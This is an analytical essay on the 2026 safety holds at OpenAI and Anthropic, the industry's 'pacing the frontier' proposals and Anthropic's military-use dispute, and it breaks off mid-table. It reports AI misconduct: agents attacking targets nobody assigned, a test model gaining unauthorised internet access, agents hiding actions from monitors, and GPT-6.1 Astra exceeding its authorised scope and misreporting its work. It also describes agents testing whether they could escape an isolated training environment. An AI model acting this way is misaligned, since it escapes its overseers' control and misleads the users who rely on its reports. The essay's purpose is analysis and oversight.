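A company can change its safety rules or wait when the rules block a model. OpenAI and Anthropic held models back at least six times between April and November 2026. A hold here means a decision to delay, pause or refuse a model's training or release for a stated safety reason.

The best-known early case came before any company had a safety framework. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, but published only a much smaller version. The company worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages, and the full one that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers dismissed the delay as a publicity stunt. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it gave up little by waiting nine months.

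In 2026 both companies had paying customers and close rivals.

| Hold | Trigger | Published rule behind it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | None | Open-ended |
| OpenAI pauses some training, late July | Security incident | No clear one | Two weeks |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra, August | Possible Critical ability in cyberattack | Preparedness Framework | At most five weeks until release |
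| OpenAI halts training and testing, September | Second security incident | No clear one | Eleven days |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Worse behaviour than the previous model | No clear one | Successor released in November |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining, November | A new, higher standard for the next model | None | At least six weeks |

Each company made these decisions itself, and only the Astra slowdown clearly followed from a rule the company had already published. The companies could therefore hold a model back when no rule required it, but they could also decide when they had waited long enough.

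### Mythos for selected users

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, traces the year's caution to Anthropic's Mythos models. In April Anthropic gave the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of organisations instead of selling it generally. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair important systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

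Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. The company set no date for lifting it and wanted better safeguards before offering models of that strength more widely.

Of the six holds, this one required the least sacrifice. The selected organisations and Anthropic's own staff could use the model. Anthropic lost the revenue it would have earned from other customers, which is hard to estimate from outside. A restricted release also does not reduce the risks of internal use, which were the main concern in OpenAI's holds that summer.

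### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks and the training process rewards good results. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while it did smaller runs to check how the model behaved.

OpenAI attributed its two-week training pause to the July incident involving Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might have Critical ability in cyberattack. The dates suggest that the incident set off the pause. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, puts the pause in late July, and OpenAI did not reach its conclusion about Astra until 7 August. The company played down the connection, describing the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically"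 in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune adds that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

The finding about Astra led to a separate slowdown, which OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework required. No government ordered the slowdown. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

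OpenAI acted earlier than the framework requires, since it had not confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. But it didn't stop all work on the model. Some training and testing already met a new, stricter security standard and continued. Many other jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to better-isolated systems, starting with safety research. Pausing only some of the work is a defensible reading of a rule that requires a halt only until the safeguards are specified. However, OpenAI wrote the security standard and judged which jobs met it.

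In February, OpenAI had instead adopted a disputed reading of the same framework and released GPT-5.3-Codex. The Astra decision also counts against the strongest version of Karnofsky's worry, that a company that must stop when it finds a danger will avoid finding one. OpenAI reported the possible danger and accepted a slowdown, though it might have been less forthcoming if the rule had required a year's wait.

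OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a sum. It estimated that its new monitoring, which is ongoing, uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it checks, although this varies a lot between jobs.

The Next Web asked in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* whether OpenAI would maintain the hold under commercial pressure. OpenAI had said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September, at most five weeks after the finding. The rule is meant to get safeguards in place, so a short hold can be successful. But the length of the hold alone doesn't show whether the engineers worked quickly or OpenAI limited the work to meet a launch date.

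Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework during the hold. OpenAI could point to something it had just learned, that a model can do damage during training and testing, whereas Anthropic had no such new finding to point to when it changed its footnote about insiders. OpenAI said the new text would connect safeguards across training and deployment. Whether the revision is stricter overall will depend on what it says about the Critical level.

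### The second halt

The problem recurred after the first pause. On 20 September a model OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to the internet, and the company paused again. Micah Carroll, who leads its preparations for AI that improves itself, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped". Inference means running a model, so this halt covered testing as well as training.

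OpenAI published its conditions for restarting, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and then have testers attack the system again. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tried to break out of the closed environment and found several unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving this work into an "offline world" with several layers of isolation.

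When a company holds a model back, a stated condition for ending the delay is more useful to outsiders than a stated length, because it shows what the company still has to do. In this case, OpenAI also decided whether it had met the condition. In a pilot review earlier that year, the outside assessors METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the assessors it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but according to Reuters, they had not verified the fixes.

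The halt was also limited, since OpenAI stopped training its next products but kept releasing finished ones. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, mentions that the company launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week after the incident.

### What changed between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2?

Before training resumed, news broke that OpenAI had also cancelled a release. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and Gangwar writes that people expected it to be much better at working without human help. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the release was cancelled because the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests. One tested how well it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other how well it reported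 what it had done.

Each fault makes the other more serious, because someone who leaves a model to work alone relies on its final report, and an inaccurate report can hide an unauthorised action.

Jain compares the model with GPT-6 Astra rather than with a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. This avoids having to decide what counts as "meaningful" or "severe", because the new model only has to behave at least as well as the old one. But the test is easy to pass if the old model behaved poorly. OpenAI could also drop the comparison next time, since it had not promised to use it.

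GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI's public account of the weeks in between is mostly about its procedures:

- On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments of the kind that aviation uses, an "aspirational north star".
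- In October, it resumed training in the offline environment.
- On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. These included testing a model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and monitoring it closely when staff use it.

OpenAI also planned to investigate what had gone wrong with GPT-6.1 and to use the same base model for further research, according to a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report by Davis (2026). A base model is what pretraining produces, so OpenAI may have traced the fault to a later stage of training that it could repeat.

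All of this could have made GPT-6.2 safer, but it doesn't show that the model behaves better. The most direct evidence would be the scores of GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on Jain's two tests. If GPT-6.2 did at least as well as GPT-6 on both, OpenAI held it to the same standard that stopped GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.2 did no better than GPT-6.1 but was monitored more closely, OpenAI replaced a requirement about the model's behavior with one about monitoring, which might still be adequate.

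### Anthropic postpones its next model

In August, when OpenAI disclosed its first pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had announced a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that the company had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January.

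The two positions are compatible, since the August statement was about the models Anthropic already had. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a paragraph in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and that the company acted "proactively". If so, the pause is the only one of the six holds that came before the model existed. At that stage there is no dangerous ability to measure yet, so there is little to check against a framework's thresholds.

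Anthropic's policy did not require the delay either, even after the company met its threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic has not tied the delay to a published rule, so no one outside the company can tell what would meet the higher standard, or whether training will start in January even if the company falls short.

Eadicicco described a pause in releases, but Amodei wrote of a delay to pretraining. The existing Claude models stay on sale, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so the cost will come later, when the next generation arrives late. The rough method that estimated about $2 billion in lost revenue for a month's delay to new models gives about $3 billion for six weeks. That is probably too high, because Anthropic can go on improving and selling models it has already pretrained.

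Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, to projects such as alignment. This may be the larger sacrifice, because the company can make up for a delayed training run by later giving it more computing power, but the reassigned staff can't do their frontier work while they are on other projects.

### Delays with no safety reason

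Frontier developers often miss their planned release dates without mentioning safety. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest version of Llama 4, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Elon Musk delayed xAI's Grok 5 from the end of 2025 to 2026 while the company was still expanding the data centre meant to train it. Siegler suggests internal politics, a lack of focus and attention to other kinds of AI as possible reasons Google had fallen behind again by August 2026.

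A six-week delay is therefore not unusual in this industry, and a company that was going to be late anyway could present the delay as caution. The best check on such a claim is evidence from before the decision. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October and named two tests on which the model did worse, so generally poor performance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence that Anthropic delayed out of caution is weaker. Amodei disclosed the delay after the original start date had passed, and outsiders have only the company's word that everything else was ready in November.

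A company might also drop a model over safety but tell the public that it didn't perform well enough, to avoid alarming customers. All six holds on record come from OpenAI and Anthropic, but holds at Google, Meta and xAI could be missing for this reason.

### Can a hold be good business?

Siegler lists three explanations a cynic might give for the companies' restraint in 2026. The companies might want to keep new competitors out, slow their spending before selling shares, or cope with a shortage of computing power.

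The shortage is the most convincing of the three. On 11 September Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was using so much capacity. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by delaying a better model, and it may have other uses for any computers that a pause leaves idle. OpenAI therefore probably gave up less through its September decisions than it would have in a normal month. But the shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI would cancel GPT-6.1 and say publicly that the model was less honest than the last one.

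Saving money is a poor explanation for Anthropic's delay, since its computing bills are the same whether or not it delays. Keeping out competitors is also a poor explanation, because a company that holds back its own model makes it easier for others to compete, though it is a possible motive for supporting strict laws.

A better commercial explanation is trust. When Altman backed a shift towards safety in September, Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported him saying that it would have a downside worth accepting to maintain confidence in American developers. GPT-6.1 fits this explanation well, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work harms paying customers first. OpenAI had much the same reason to hold it back as a carmaker has to fix faulty brakes before a launch. Skill at cyberattack, by contrast, mostly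 harms outsiders, and some customers want it. The restriction on Mythos and the slowdown on Astra are therefore better evidence that a company will protect people who aren't its customers.

Holding a model back protects the public equally whether or not the motive is commercial, but the motive affects how long the restraint is likely to last. A company that waits to keep the public's confidence will probably wait less once the public stops paying attention.

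The companies reply that holding back put them at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI stopped part of its training in the summer, while Anthropic saw no need to. On 30 November, the day Amodei disclosed Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on superintelligence but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In both of the two-company games described earlier, the worst outcome for a company is to wait while its rival goes ahead, yet each company did wait. Either the wait was too short to do much damage, or continuing looked dangerous for the company itself. Both are plausible for OpenAI, which had already had one public incident and could expect lawsuits and regulation after another.

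Amodei argues that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month gap. That is a serious sacrifice for a company that believes the next model may decide the race, but Anthropic still chose a delay it could withstand, as OpenAI did with its delays of two weeks and eleven days. Apart from the restriction on Mythos, which gave selected customers access from the start, none of these holds had lasted long enough by early December to make a company lose its place at the frontier.

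## Did the September 2026 call to slow down hold?

On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now called SpaceXAI, publicly supported slowing AI development. At least three of the four companies were preparing new models. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, Google was training Gemini 4, and Anthropic was two months from launching Claude Fable 5.2. These companies therefore had to decide almost at once how slowing down should apply to a particular model.

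### Who should decide the pace?

In June, Anthropic and OpenAI had published different answers to this question. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, Anthropic wanted the leading developers to work out a coordinated way to stop, so that the world would have "the option to slow or temporarily pause". Developers would need to verify that rivals around the world had slowed down and that nobody was using the slowdown "to jump ahead in secret". OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments should set the rules and that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

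Anthropic held that a slowdown had to wait for a way to check on rivals, and OpenAI held that it had to wait for governments. Both positions are reasonable, and neither required the company to do anything yet.

The employee letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", combined the two ideas. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. The more than 1,200 signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the letter did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of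 the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to pause later, not a pause now.

That made the letter easy to sign, since the government would do the work and the companies could carry on. But it did put senior people from four rival companies on record as worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

### Nine hours on a Saturday

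*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went much further than the letter, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly for two reasons. First, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

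The plan had three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

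Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington and that Musk quoted it an hour later, writing "Dario is right." At 12.30 p.m. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but added that "the details need working through".

All four therefore accepted that AI was advancing uncomfortably fast and that Amodei's general approach was right. Altman accepted somewhat more than the others. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

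The essay left the hard questions for later.

| Question | Amodei's answer in September | What nobody had agreed |
|---|---|---|
| How slow? | Slow enough for safety work to keep up; even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk | A rate of progress |
| Measured how? | Companies would set limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress | The unit |
| Checked by whom? | Embedded evaluators, such as METR | Whether Google and SpaceXAI would admit them |
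| What about China? | Slow down by no more than the American lead | The size of that lead |

If the American lead over China is shorter than a year, developers in democratic countries could keep the agreement perfectly and still not gain the extra year Amodei hoped for. He presumably saw this, since the third step is meant to get around the problem.

The word "pacing" could also cover almost any release. Amodei wrote that it means companies take adequate time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A company could launch a new model every month and still be pacing, if each launch would otherwise have come sooner.

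### Two kinds of suspicion

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, responded late that night by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, people would know the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by the companies to get rules written in their favour.

This test is good but slightly unfair, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a joint rule without being willing to act first. Its failure to do so would not prove that the call was a trick.

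Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down, and a slowdown that preserves the current order suits the company in front. That can't explain why Musk agreed, since SpaceXAI was not in front, but a trailing company also has reason to support a slowdown if it expects only the leaders to slow down.

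### What did they release next?

Within a week, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 had declared the slowdown empty talk. Its article *Gemini 4 Pro疑似泄露，“AI减速”又成空话* (2026) collected signs that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all testing their next models, though much of this was rumour. Users of Arena, a site where people compare models without knowing which is which, had found a model labelled as Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash that performed far better than the real Flash, and guessed that it was Gemini 4 Pro. Others had spotted the name "gpt-6-sol" in a list of OpenAI's models.

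The overall picture was still right. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Google had released Gemini 4 by early December. In between, OpenAI halted training for eleven days and cancelled GPT-6.1.

Google's conduct is the hardest to reconcile with its endorsement. On 14 September, two days after Hassabis called Amodei's direction correct, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind published a method called Dream-RSI, in which AI agents improve their own strategies for exploring a problem. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the first of the two dangers in Amodei's essay. The researchers must have done the work well before that weekend, so the paper doesn't show that Google ignored its own statement. But Google has since announced neither a hold nor a rule for when it would impose one.

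There is almost nothing to test for SpaceXAI. Musk wrote only three words and did not say that the company would do anything differently, so no later Grok model could contradict them.

### Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after the essay. In response to the objection that this contradicted its call to slow down, Anthropic said it had called for "pacing, not pausing". It also said it had held back some of the model's research skills during training.

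The first reply is accurate, as the essay shows, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic had slowed down. That depends on how fast the company would have moved otherwise, which outsiders can't observe. Four days before the launch, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. This finding is the closest thing to a measurement, and it came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

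The second reply is more interesting because, if Anthropic deliberately made a product worse at AI research, it gave up something customers might have paid for, and did so in the area Amodei had said was most dangerous. But the sacrifice would mainly slow other people's research, since Anthropic does its own with whatever models it has inside the company.

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November, that appear in charts the company published in December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. OpenAI also had an unreleased model from November.

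Release dates are a poor guide to whether the frontier has slowed. Parekh relays an Axios report that many employees at both companies no longer believed their most capable internal models were safe to release, and that some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Keeping models internal would look like restraint to the public, but it would do nothing about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company.

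### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, both companies tried to say what pacing should mean. Amodei published a second essay in the morning, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a much shorter statement a few hours later.

Amodei again rejected a pause and set out five principles for legislation, one of which is a speed limit. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and regulators could extend it. Anthropic then adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model "that advances the frontier of capabilities", it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. By then, Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators and delayed the start of its next pretraining run.

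OpenAI's first principle is that there should be limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", and that these limits should evolve. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman saying that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and human capabilities grow. The second principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

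| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | How soon a new model can help to build the next | How far AI gets ahead of people |
| When a company may proceed | After a fixed wait | After it has shown that its safeguards are sufficient |
| Figure | 14 days now, 60 to 90 days in law | None in either principle |
| Who checks | Embedded evaluators and a regulator | No outside body named |

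*Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) sums up the difference as concern about how fast AI advances versus how much smarter than us it should get. The two limits could work together, since a waiting period alone only postpones a dangerous model and a ceiling alone lets companies race up to it.

Like the Seoul commitments, OpenAI's version sets no numbers. The commentator Stephen Downes called OpenAI's two principles a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the second principle, which would at least put the burden of proof on the developer. But the developer could raise its own limit as its confidence grows, so outsiders would have little to hold it to.

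Anthropic's 14-day rule is much easier to check. It specifies a length and a starting point, and it forbids a particular use of a particular model, so an embedded evaluator with access to the company's logs could tell whether staff had broken it. The phrase about advancing the frontier is looser, because Anthropic decides which models do that, and a series of small improvements might never trigger the wait.

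### How much time would the wait buy?

On the best available estimate, the waiting periods would not much delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put the waiting periods into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to superintelligence |
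|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. At the rate in the second row, each day of waiting adds about 2.1 days of delay, so a one-year delay would require waiting about 174 days after every new model. The wait would probably have to be longer than that, because each day adds less delay as the wait grows (2.6 days at a 14-day wait, 2.1 at a 60-day wait).

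The forecasting model is speculative, and its builders are not neutral, since they want a pause in AI research as soon as possible and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, one of them, Lifland (2026), calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks many years of slowdown are needed. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that a domestic slowdown probably can't be enough.

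Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reaches a similar answer for the 14-day rule with a cruder calculation. It assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days, and only if all research on new capabilities stopped during each wait. Häggström compares the offer to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

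Amodei argues that two weeks is enough to break the tightest form of the loop, in which a new model starts improving its successor at once, and that it gives researchers a chance to study the model first. He calls the rule a first small step and concedes that it is much shorter than the period he wants in law. Two weeks might be useful for studying new models before relying on them, but it does almost nothing to slow frontier development.

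Investors did not seem to expect the wait and the training delay to do Anthropic serious harm. Parekh notes that the company's shares, which were publicly traded by then, rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, though share prices move for many reasons.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a more basic objection, to Amodei's claim that Anthropic can pull its rivals towards better safety practices by leading the field. Mowshowitz argues that a company that races ahead to set an example also makes its rivals race, and considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

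### A dispute about the unit

Companies can slow down by an agreed amount only if they agree on how to measure their speed. On 17 September, five days after the first essay, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. By August, Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent early in the year. Anthropic said it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing.

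OpenAI proposed something else. On 22 November, Pachocki published a curve of the company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point at which OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely fragments the model is choosing between. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

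Pachocki wants developers to adopt shared limits and not to cross the first one until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a specific milestone. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review in December.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised Pachocki's article and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that loss does not reflect what a model learns later, in reinforcement learning. The figures below, collected from Kaplan's post in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show OpenAI's loss alongside an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses.

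| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the rule would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four models.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can shift a model's loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. The third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could spend the time below the cap finding better ways to train.

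OpenAI's proposed measure oddly leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage the company stopped when it became alarmed in the summer. It is also odd that Anthropic postponed pretraining in November, since it warns against limiting pretraining alone.

The companies' loss figures also can't be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own private computer code, and some code is easier to predict. Outsiders can compare how steeply the two curves fall, but not how high they are. An outside assessor could fix this by testing every company's models on the same secret text. Companies would then no longer be grading their own models, though the test would not address reinforcement learning.

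OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than the coverage suggests. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that they agree on measuring but not on the limit, and AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) adds that they also disagree on the unit. But Kaplan himself says Pachocki proposed limits based on "loss and other measurements". Kaplan also wants several measures, covering general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and he intends to share data with OpenAI. A better unit won't settle the harder question of the number at which everyone stops.

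### Empty words or an unfinished agreement?

One reading of these twelve weeks is that the agreement failed as soon as the companies had products to release. Three of the four companies launched stronger models, Anthropic's development ran at twice the previous year's speed, and no common rule came into force. The other reading is that the companies reached an early agreement in principle in September and have been working out its content since.

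The launches are weaker evidence for the first reading than they seem, because the September agreement never ruled them out. Anthropic's speed is stronger evidence. Amodei asked for slower progress, but the only outside measurement, made by METR in October, showed faster progress. However, that assessment could hardly have captured the effect of an essay published in September.

For Anthropic and OpenAI, the second reading fits better. In June they disagreed about who should decide the pace. By December each had held back models or training at some sacrifice, Anthropic had a written rule with a number in it, and both had published data that developers normally guard closely. This is roughly the move from abstractions to particulars that Sunstein describes. Both companies also slowed down somewhat without a law, which partly answers Sacks's challenge.

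The first reading is closer to the truth for the group of four. Google and SpaceXAI endorsed the direction but have added little in public since. An agreement that only two of the leading developers are working out is fragile, because either can cite Google as a reason to give up.

The pessimistic reading would be more likely if Anthropic shortened its 14-day wait just after a rival's launch, or decided then that an important new model doesn't "advance the frontier". It would also be more likely if Anthropic began pretraining in January without explaining how it met its higher standard, if OpenAI set its first limit just beyond the model it was about to train, or if either company stopped publishing its curve once the curve made it look bad.

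The optimistic reading would be strongest if the companies named a stopping point before any of them had a model near it, and one of them then stopped on reaching it. Short of that, it would help if Google and SpaceXAI published comparable data, or if embedded evaluators confirmed from the logs that Anthropic had kept to its waiting period. Anthropic's September measures offer another check. If pacing is real, the share of research that Claude leads should at least rise more slowly than it did between February and August.

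## Did shared limits on military use hold?

Developers limit what customers may do with their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said they opposed using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, challenged both limits by insisting on contracts that allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused, while OpenAI and Google signed.

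### Two uses that Anthropic ruled out

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that by January 2026 those terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

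*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave a different reason for each limit. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic therefore wanted to forbid something the law allows. Amodei also argued that current models are not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. But he accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", so this limit could lapse as models improve.

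Both limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

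Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

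On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence business, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February and said the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other Claude as essential.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems. Michael still kept negotiating, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

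Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. It estimated that the full sanctions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It refused even after Hegseth had explicitly threatened it, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a frontier developer keeping a limit despite the risk of serious harm to its business.

On the day of the ultimatum, Anthropic also dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short, citing less careful rivals. But it kept its limits on military use, even though rivals were ready to supply the Pentagon. A plausible reason for the difference is that refusing the Pentagon put revenue at risk, while a long halt in training could have left the company behind other leading developers.

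### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
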